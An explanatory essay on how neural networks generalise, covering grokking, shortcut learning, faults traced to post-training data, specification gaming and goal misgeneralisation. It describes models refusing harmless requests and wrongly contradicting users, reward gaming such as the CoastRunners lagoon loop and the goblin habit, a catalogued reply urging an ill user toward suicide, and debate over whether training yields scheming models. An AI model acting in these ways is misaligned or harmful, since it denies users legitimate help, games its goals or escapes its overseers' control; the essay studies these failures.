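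A model trained on a set of sums fitted them early but did very badly on unseen ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After thousands more passes through the same data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and named them grokking. The length of the run decided which of the two rules the developers got, since stopping early would have left them with a model that fitted every training example but could not add.

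Nanda and colleagues worked out the later rule from the network's weights and internal activity. First the network converts each number n into points on circles, with coordinates cos(2πkn/113) and sin(2πkn/113), for five values of k. It then multiplies and adds these coordinates to obtain the cosine and sine for a + b, using the school identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the corresponding one for the sine. Finally it gives each possible answer c a score, which is roughly a weighted sum of

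cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the five values of k. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Adding 9 and 5 on a twelve-hour clock shows how this works with a single circle. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. On the larger clock, a single circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer eight places off still scores 0.998. The same wrong answer scores −0.42 with k = 52, so summing the scores over several circles puts the right answer clearly ahead. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five components, the network could no longer add, while removing the others did not impair its addition.

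They also found that the jump was less sudden than it looked from the test score. The trigonometric method grew gradually in the weights while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low, because the memorised answers still dominated the output. Accuracy rose when training removed the memorised answers from the weights. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, was important here, presumably because storing some 3,800 separate answers takes more weight than one method that covers them all.

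Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, explain such jumps by how quickly a network learns different patterns. It memorises quickly, but memorising generalises badly, and training eventually favours the trigonometric method, which is slower to learn but generalises well. In their runs on modular division, the networks learned even sooner that zero divided by anything is zero, so accuracy on unseen problems rose slightly above chance before falling again. They suggest that weight decay speeds up grokking by hindering memorisation, but they mention research on other tasks in which weight decay stopped networks from learning the slower patterns. Longer training with weight decay therefore will not always produce the intended rule.

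Zhong and colleagues later gave the name Clock to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found. Their second method, Pizza, also places the numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding the angles. On a twelve-hour clock, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 7 o'clock. The point halfway between 11 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each such line corresponds to one answer, so the network can get the answer from the line. Together, the lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza.

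Pizza has a weakness that Clock lacks. The numbers 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but they lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. On a clock with an odd number of hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal, and the networks compensate by using several circles. This weakness helped Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart, because the margin by which the right answer wins depends on how far apart the two numbers are in a Pizza network, but hardly at all in a Clock network. The architecture influences which method a network learns. Clock needs multiplication, which a transformer can easily do with its attention mechanism, and networks with weakened attention tended to learn Pizza.

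### Same answers, different mechanisms

Clock and Pizza networks that get all 12,769 sums right behave identically on this task, so correct answers don't show which mechanism a network uses. Kvinge and colleagues point out that even a look-up table would pass a test of whether a network gives the same answer for a + b and b + a. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants sums on this clock, but it does matter when the task grows or training continues.

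Kvinge and colleagues extended the task by leaving some numbers out of training altogether. A person who knows what zero does can add it to an unfamiliar number. None of the networks could do this reliably, although they had learned to add the numbers they had seen. On sums with one unfamiliar number, the networks gave the same answer for a + b and b + a more often than chance, but far from always.

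Yang and Park's city models are good evidence on the effect of further training. The researchers took two models that had generalised badly after fine-tuning, and trained the versions from before fine-tuning to imitate the outputs of a model that generalised well. These versions already chose the same next symbol as the good model 81% of the time, and imitation raised this to 83% or 84%. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on questions that mixed the two groups of cities was still only about 7%. When the researchers instead trained them to match the good model's internal representation of the cities, and continued this training during fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 28% in one and 27% in the other.

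In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park gave models the true coordinates of every city in a form the network could use, and accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. Accuracy stayed at 17% when the coordinates were assigned to the wrong cities, so the gain came from the correct map rather than the extra input. Across the original 278 models, those whose weights changed least during fine-tuning tended to generalise best (r = −0.40).

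This suggests that when many rules fit a small fine-tuning dataset, the model tends to learn one that its existing representations make easy to express. In practical terms, inductive bias in fine-tuning can be understood as this tendency. It may also help to explain why narrow training sometimes has broad effects, since there is evidence that a broadly harmful rule is easier to learn than a narrow one.

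### Can one predict training by counting?

Some arguments about future AI systems rest on counting possibilities rather than on the details of inductive bias. A prominent one, which Joe Carlsmith examines in *Scheming AIs* (2023), concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can later pursue goals of its own. A model needs fairly specific goals to do well in training without scheming, whereas almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme. Because there are in that sense more possible schemers, the argument goes, training will probably produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the large number of routes to scheming only makes it a possibility to take seriously, and he grants that this version is "not especially principled".

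Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100,000,000 possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training set is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

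a number with more than 430 million digits. Almost none of these functions get even half of the other problems right. If each were equally likely, the network would have had practically no chance of learning to add, yet it did generalise to new problems.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples, and obtained some that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. These bad networks were often close, in parameter space, to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should treat all outcomes as equally likely unless there is a reason not to. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

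Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* counts the wrong things. He argued that one should count programs or parameter settings instead of functions, and that many more of these produce a simple function than a complex one. A commenter on the paper's Alignment Forum version illustrates this with a network that has one megabyte of memory, or 8,000,000 bits. If a table of memorised answers fills half of it, the other half can hold anything, which leaves 2^4,000,000 possible settings. A short program for addition that takes up 8,000 bits leaves 2^7,992,000. This way of counting predicts that the network will generalise, which agrees with the experiments on random weights.

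The objection defends counting as a method, but it does not show that training will produce schemers. That conclusion would require more parameter settings to produce scheming than honest behaviour, and nobody has counted them. Hubinger accepts that researchers do not understand the parameter space of real networks well enough to do so.

Some writers therefore argue that a bias towards simplicity favours schemers, because a schemer can have a very simple goal. Carlsmith thinks such discussions are often "problematically vague" about which notion of simplicity they use. Belrose and Pope offer another parody, in which a network that memorises its training data and outputs a constant everywhere else is simpler than one that generalises. This parody is weaker than their first because the complete rule has to include the memorised answers. For 992 sums, the answers alone would take about 14,000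 bits, and a program for addition can be far shorter.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a milder position, based on a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle concerns the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until one specifies how to draw the chord. Counts of possible goals have the same problem, and the essay gives them less weight the further they are from how developers actually train models. In the discussion of the essay, its author compares this to biology,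 where only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

The success of neural networks does not settle what goals they will acquire. Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that good generalisation shows that training favours some kinds of model, but not that it rules out schemers. A schemer would pursue the same goal in training and in use, so in one sense it generalises perfectly. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning favours networks that "generalize the way humans want", since deep learning would otherwise have no economic value. Another commenter on the Alignment Forum says developers have simply become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalise from given data. When a model goes wrong, they look for something the training examples have in common by accident, collect more varied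 ones and train again.

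## Incidental patterns in the training data

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training distribution by using a feature that happens to accompany the intended one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. A model could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on held-out pictures with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using position.

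*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines shortcuts more formally. An input feature is relevant if the developers intend the model to use it. A correlation between any other feature and the right answer is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Whether a model takes a shortcut therefore depends on what its developers want. A program that sorts birds by whether there is water in the background takes a shortcut if its task is to recognise the bird, but not if its task is to recognise the habitat. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from how the data was collected, for example if the only photographer who signs her pictures took all the waterbird photographs. A larger and more random sample would remove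 the correlation with the signature, but the correlation with water would remain.

Noise, overfitting and gaps in the training data also cause errors, but these differ from the errors caused by shortcuts. If a labeller marks 2% of the sheep and goats wrongly at random, the result is noise, and no feature of the photographs predicts which labels are wrong. A program that overfits by memorising its 10,000 photographs does badly on the held-out test, whereas one that uses a shortcut passes. A program trained without photographs of animals in snow may be unreliable on them. A program that uses rock as a shortcut for goats makes predictable mistakes, calling a sheep on a cliff a goat and a goat in a meadow a sheep. Developers can therefore test for a suspected shortcut by changing the background and keeping the animal the same.

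Networks often learn shortcuts because the accompanying feature is simpler than the relevant one, as when a network relied on handwritten digits instead of the cars and trucks. Steinmann and colleagues add that a model may rely on a feature because it is less noisy. For example, a cliff is easier to make out through a muddy lens than an animal's ears. According to Geirhos and colleagues, even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

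### A legend about tanks and a documented case

The best-known example of a shortcut probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of woodland. The network passes a held-out test but fails in the Pentagon's own trials. The photographer had taken the pictures of tanks on cloudy days and those of empty woods on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

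The writer Gwern collected many versions of this story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original report behind any of them. The versions differ on whose tanks they were, how anyone discovered the fault, and whether the network had used clouds, shadows or differences in film development. The likely origin is a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in the audience, suggested that the speaker's network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. L. N. Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at that time, but their processing removed overall brightness. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

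Gwern accepts that datasets can mislead networks in this way but thinks the legend exaggerates the danger. In a 2011 comparison that Gwern cites, a car-recognition program's score fell from 57% to 36% when researchers moved it from one photo collection to another, so it still recognised some cars. Gwern also quotes a real case from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the classifier used the bubbles instead of the insects to tell the classes apart.

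The hospital X-ray case is much better documented. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

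A network trained on scans from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan would score 0.861 on the first test. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone, so much of its apparent skill came from recognising the hospital.

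A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the scans from these two hospital systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source, so cropping out the token would not have hidden it.

Zech and colleagues then tested the cause by drawing training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from the two hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new scans from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana scans. A developer who tested only on scans from the two hospitals would have chosen the second model, despite its lower score in Indiana. The Indiana set contained 39 cases of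 pneumonia, so the scores on it are imprecise, but all four unbalanced training sets led to a significant drop there and the balanced one did not.

Such failures depend on what differs between the sites. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* found that a COVID-19 classifier generalized between institutions, but not between X-ray devices with different types of response function. A response function relates the radiation a detector receives to the brightness it records.

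### Why post-training data seldom show where a behaviour should stop

An X-ray either shows pneumonia or does not, even if radiologists sometimes disagree. It is harder to say when an assistant should contradict a user, refuse a request or reply with code. Developers want each of these behaviours in some situations but not others, and usually teach them with separate datasets.

Suppose one team writes 1,000 harmful requests with refusals, and another writes 1,000 programming questions with answers. The first team is showing the model how to refuse, so it has little reason to include harmless requests that merely look suspicious, and the second team has no reason to include them either. The combined data therefore give little indication of where refusals should stop. The model is meant to refuse requests because they are harmful, but the two sets probably also differ in length, vocabulary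 and punctuation, and the model could use any of these to decide when to refuse.

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, call this "chunky post-training", after the separate chunks of data. They consider it related to shortcut learning, with the added difficulty that the data rarely specify the full boundary of a behaviour. In one of their examples, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a PHP function called purchaseVoucher, and the model refused, warning that the request was dangerous and probably illegal. The researchers attribute the refusal to financial words such as "invoice" and "voucher", although they could not inspect Anthropic's training data.

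*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar problem in causal terms. Whoever assembles a dataset chooses both the task it teaches and the assistant's character in every example. The task and character therefore always occur together, and ordinary fine-tuning gives the model no way to learn one without the other.

### Finding the faults and tracing them to the data

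The search program that Murray and colleagues built assembles each prompt from up to five short descriptions, such as "The query is in Russian", and scores the reply from 0 to 100. The weight of each description a in the next round is the sum of the scores of the retained prompts that contain it:

w(a) = Σ sⱼ

If a description appears in two retained prompts that scored 91 and 73, its weight is 164. A description that appears only in a prompt that scored 31 has a weight of 31, so the program will pick the first about five times as often.

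The table gives the share of genuine faults among the 75 prompts that each search kept, not the rate of error in ordinary use.

| Model | Contradicts a user who is right | Refuses a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 85% | 97% |

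The comparison between models is rough. The descriptions of prompts came from Tülu 3's training data, which may have made that model's faults easier to find. A low figure can also mean that the search failed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this for needless mathematics, where no model exceeded 24%. Opus 4.5 did well on refusals but had other faults. When a user wrote about having accidentally locked a son in his room, it treated the message as an amusing riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey.

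To find causes, the researchers needed a model with public training data. They used Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from Meta's Llama 3.1 with about 940,000 fine-tuning examples. A language model first listed ten features of every prompt and ten of every response in these examples. The tracing program then analysed each faulty reply.

1. It picks out the features of the reply that make it faulty, such as the presence of long code.
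2. It finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data.
3. It counts which kinds of prompt those responses belong to.
4. It reports the feature of the user's prompt that has the highest count.

Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a prompt about language used elaborate words. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 belonged to prompts with very formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. The model also sometimes said that other companies' language models came from Ai2, an error that traces to only 220 examples about who had made Tülu 3.

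Other patterns affected test scores. One mathematics dataset makes up 6.8% of the fine-tuning data. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. In addition, 65% of the dataset's responses use sympy, a software package for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to sympy, so it can only make up the package's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their meaning, the model's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. Further training with rewards for correct mathematical answers did not remove this behaviour.

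They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of another part of the training data, in which the assistant extracts facts from a passage and often answers in one word. Tülu 3 left out its reasoning, which made its replies 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, which was trained on different data, was hardly affected.

The comparison with Qwen2 is useful because formatting effects can have other causes. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* reports that a Claude Haiku model scored higher on a programming test when the questions contained more typos. The grading program read only the last block of code in each answer, and with more typos the model more often wrote a single block instead of several. The apparent gain vanished once the researchers graded all the blocks.

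### From 250 examples to denying that Franklin invented the lightning rod

The tracing program finds correlations, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models with altered data. They started with coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to challenge a user's false assumptions. About 250 of the prompts ask when someone invented something he did not invent. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response is that he didn't.

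In these examples, the claim is always false and the question always has the form "When did X invent Y?" A model can fit them by rejecting false claims or by rejecting any claim in that form. True claims about inventions would distinguish the two rules, as the red circle did for the coloured shapes, but this part of the data has none. Tülu 3 learned to reject some true claims as well. If asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he did not.

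The researchers trained several models, varying how many false claims the assistant rejects and how many true claims it accepts in the training data. Models rejected true claims less often when the data included fewer of the false claims or more of the true ones, and every model still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Leaving out the rest of coconot also made models reject true claims less often. The error therefore came partly from the invention questions and partly from a general tendency to contradict, which the models had learned from the other examples.

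A second experiment examined a harmless pattern in the output of Tülu 3, which often ends its solution to a two-part mathematics problem with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples contain this phrase. When the researchers deleted it from all of them, the retrained models never used it, and when they deleted it from some, the models used it less often.

These experiments are good evidence of cause, but they cover only fine-tuning on example responses, not the reinforcement learning that normally follows. In the released versions of Tülu 3, later training strengthened some of the unwanted patterns and weakened others, and the researchers found no way to predict which. The patterns they measured also appeared in the larger models. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share the same fine-tuning data, and all of them picked up these patterns.

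### What is known about "Is 5+8=13?"

The denial of 5+8=13 looks much like the denial of Franklin's invention. Murray and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a grid of small sums and found that it rejected most of them. The main exceptions were sums where the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake less consistently.

A language model writes its reply from left to right, which may explain why the answer contradicts itself. If something in the question makes "No" the most likely first word, the model has to continue from there. Replies that begin with "No" usually go on to give a correction, and the model calculates the right sum for it.

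It is less clear what makes "No" likely. The instructions for the search for contradictions include the suspicion that developers had "overtrained the assistant on anti-hallucination or anti-conspiracy training". Examples of that kind, such as those in coconot, teach a model to reject made-up facts. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), which measured how far users' suggestions sway a model's answers, provides some circumstantial support. It found that a Claude Haiku model tended to lean away from what the user suggested, even without special instructions.

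Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the wordings that led Haiku 4.5 to answer incorrectly. It answered "no" to "Is 2.0+5=7?" every time, but to "Is 2+5.0=7?" only 5% of the time. It never answered "no" when the sum was in brackets or when both numbers were written as words. Given the Tülu 3 experiments, the most plausible explanation is an incidental pattern in the training data. Only Anthropic can check this, because it would require finding the suspected examples, removing them and retraining the model.

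People who use the model in Anthropic's own apps may see the error less often than programmers who call it directly, because the apps add standing instructions, which generally made the faults in the study rarer. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* shows that the company was still updating these instructions in November 2026. Ordinary context can have a similar effect. When Murray and colleagues placed sample exchanges before the invention questions, Tülu 3 rejected true claims less often, even if the samples were themselves rejections, probably because the model had learned the pattern from short, standalone questions.

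### Newer models

The models in the study date from late 2025 or earlier, and later models have similar faults. The largest collection of examples is *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue from the research organisation Transluce. It contains more than 175,000 annotated conversations from six models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Ultra. The conversations are grouped into over 1,300 patterns of behaviour, each a response to a single user message.

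The researchers searched for prompts in two ways. One method used a model's internals to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and the other generated and tested prompts in large numbers. Another model classified the replies by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. An automated search tends to find any gap in the definition of a behaviour, so people checked the classifications and the researchers revised the questions until the model's results matched the human judgements. An early version of the classifier labelled advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm.

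Some entries in the catalogue are merely odd, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering an English question about the ethics of an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. Others are dangerous. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a seriously ill user that the only way to relieve his family of his medical bills was to end his life. Some behaviours appear in about 1% of replies to a given prompt and others nearly every time, but the catalogue, like the earlier study, can't show how often they occur in ordinary conversations. Chowdhury and colleagues say they do not yet have good explanations for the Russian reply or the advice to the ill user, so attributing either to an incidental pattern would be premature.

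Results for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave three versions of Claude Opus the same 141 biology prompts. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that its predecessor had usually answered, and answered none that its predecessor had usually refused. The refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for legitimate ones fell from 0.67 to 0.23. A deliberate policy change could have caused this as easily as an accident in the data.

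*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that in one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to choose between a gamble and a sure option 89% of the time when the gamble came first, and 1% of the time when the sure option did. The order of two options should not matter so much, but the refusals came from a safety filter whose decisions come without explanations, and the model's own training data may have had nothing to do with them. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 refused none of the questions.

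Odd habits can also come from rewards instead of example responses. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a list on the forum LessWrong, includes the goblins that appeared in the metaphors of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced this habit to a reward.

### Does a traceable fault mean a fixable one?

Murray and colleagues find their results reassuring. They argue that many surprising behaviours are "not mysterious emergent phenomena" but reflect structure in the training data, and that a fault with an identifiable cause can in principle be fixed. The invention questions support this view well. The researchers found the examples responsible, balanced them by adding true claims, and got a better model without losing the behaviour the examples were meant to teach.

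Knowing which patterns to look for is difficult. Each search in the study began with a description of a fault somebody had already thought of. Even when a problem is known, people may find it hard to see the pattern behind it. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards with 100% accuracy. They noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's system stored its images with black and white reversed.

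Removing the obvious examples may also fail to prevent a behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers filtered out examples of unwanted behaviours by searching for characteristic text, but training on preferences between answers still tended to strengthen those behaviours. For one of them, writing questionable fan fiction, they found many more related examples in data from an earlier training stage. This supports the claim that such behaviour has causes in the data, but a developer who searches only one stage can miss most of the relevant examples.

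Mixing in ordinary data does not always restore ordinary behaviour either. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Expertise*, studied models that answer questions about images. After fine-tuning on biomedical material, one model's accuracy on a general visual test fell from 55% to 35%. The fine-tuning had shifted the model's internal activity towards biomedical answers by about the same amount whether the image was real or blank. Making half of the training data general reduced the model's insensitivity to images by only about a fifth. Penalising the shift directly during training made it at least 20 times smaller. Two other families of models showed the shift but lost almost none of their sensitivity to images, so the same data need not cause the same fault in every design.

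Some patterns have no visible effect when developers test the model. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), researchers trained a model on documents about a fictional character who explains science playfully, as if to a rubber duck, and discourages human friendships. The documents changed the model's behaviour very little at first. When the researchers later fine-tuned the model only to explain science in the playful style, it also began to encourage users to end their friendships. A model that had not seen the documents did not do this after the same fine-tuning. A test for hostility to friendship before the fine-tuning would have found little.

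## Wrong rewards, and right rewards that teach the wrong goal

Developers who use reinforcement learning supply a reward instead of example answers, and this can fail in two ways. In specification gaming, the system earns a high reward in a way its developers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that earned the same reward during training, and competently pursues it in new situations. Some researchers call the first an outer alignment failure and the second an inner alignment failure.

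*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a wrong reward from a wrongly learned goal by whether the unwanted behaviour scores well under the training reward. Suppose a robot earns a point for every sock it drops into a laundry basket. If it learns to tip out the basket and start again, it earns plenty of points, so the reward is wrong. Now suppose every sock in training was white, and once in use the robot fills the basket with white napkins. It earns no points for napkins, so the reward was right but the robot learned the wrong goal.

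The two faults need different repairs. Developers can stop the robot from tipping out the basket by improving the reward. Napkins already earn nothing, so to fix that fault the developers have to leave some napkins on the floor during training.

### The boat race and CoinRun

The best-known case of specification gaming dates from 2016, when Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and they used these points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored more than it would have by finishing.

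Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a common source of such faults is that reward functions often mix people's real goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Hitting targets presumably looked like a fair sign that a boat was making progress, but in the lagoon it was not.

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent (a model that chooses actions, here moves in the game) starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, with enough variety that the agent could not have succeeded by memorising a few sequences of moves.

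The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, which earns nothing under the reward as written. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, just as "red" and "square" gave the same answers in the coloured shapes example.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and a larger share reduced it further. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin missed it slightly less often than an agent unable to see coins would have. This need not mean that it was partly pursuing the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, finds that its standard agent did 3.63% better than a baseline and suggests that the agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters, lava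 and dead ends. It also reports that an agent trained by another method, ACE, learned the intended goal. The ACE agent kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. They tested the effect of frequent feedback in a maze where keys open chests and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so each key the agent collected let it open another chest. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it already held.

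In another experiment, the reward during training was always a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned to seek the colour. That is a mistake if the developers wanted lines but not if they wanted yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both.

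Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. A model misgeneralises its goal in a new setting if

1. it has the abilities that the intended goal requires there,
2. its behaviour does not fit the intended goal, and
3. its behaviour does fit some other goal.

In this sense, a model has an ability if a small adjustment, such as a better prompt or a short fine-tuning run, would bring it out. Shah and colleagues call this part of the definition provisional. Behaviour fits a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, even if the network contains no representation of the goal.

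The first condition excludes systems that break. In one of their examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know, and during training it can follow a partner that does know. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of ability. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent moved as skilfully as before and followed it despite repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, although its inputs included the rewards it had just received. The reward never favoured following the partner, but training included a separate loss for predicting the partner's position, which may have encouraged the agent to follow it.

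An agent can learn a substitute goal even when the training data contain evidence against it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, using shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present in training episodes, which lasted 25 steps. In longer tests, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although only apples had ever earned it a positive reward. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

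In these cases, "correct" describes only the reward. The developers also supplied the levels, and nothing in the CoinRun levels distinguished the coin from the right-hand end. Shah and colleagues similarly describe the feedback as underspecified rather than wrong. They also note that they designed many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

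### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in metaphors. Use of the words rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". Its instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average number of mentions per response was about 78 times higher in Nerdy responses than in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

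OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure does not show how large the advantage was, but even a small one can have a large effect when training applies it many times.

The goblins in the Nerdy style were a harmless case of specification gaming. The developers wanted playful language, but their reward gave extra credit for mentioning creatures, so the model mentioned them more often.

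The same explanation does not cover the remaining third of the mentions. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training the words also became more common without those instructions, and by nearly the same proportion. The habit had spread from responses that the Nerdy reward scored to responses it never scored. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, although mentioning goblins is hardly a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a faulty objective and unwanted generalisation can occur together, and both seem to have occurred here.

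A third route was through fine-tuning data, because developers often reuse a model's own outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Those examples made goblins part of the specification, so a model that mentioned them was imitating its examples correctly, much as Tülu 3 did when it ended its solutions with "I hope it is correct".

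OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It had already begun training GPT-5.5, which used the words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI also added a written instruction to Codex, its programming tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or any other creature, unless it is clearly relevant.

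There is direct evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured goblins, but weaker evidence for how they spread. OpenAI compared rates over the course of training and did not report two training runs that differed only in this reward, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from generalisation and how much from the reused outputs.

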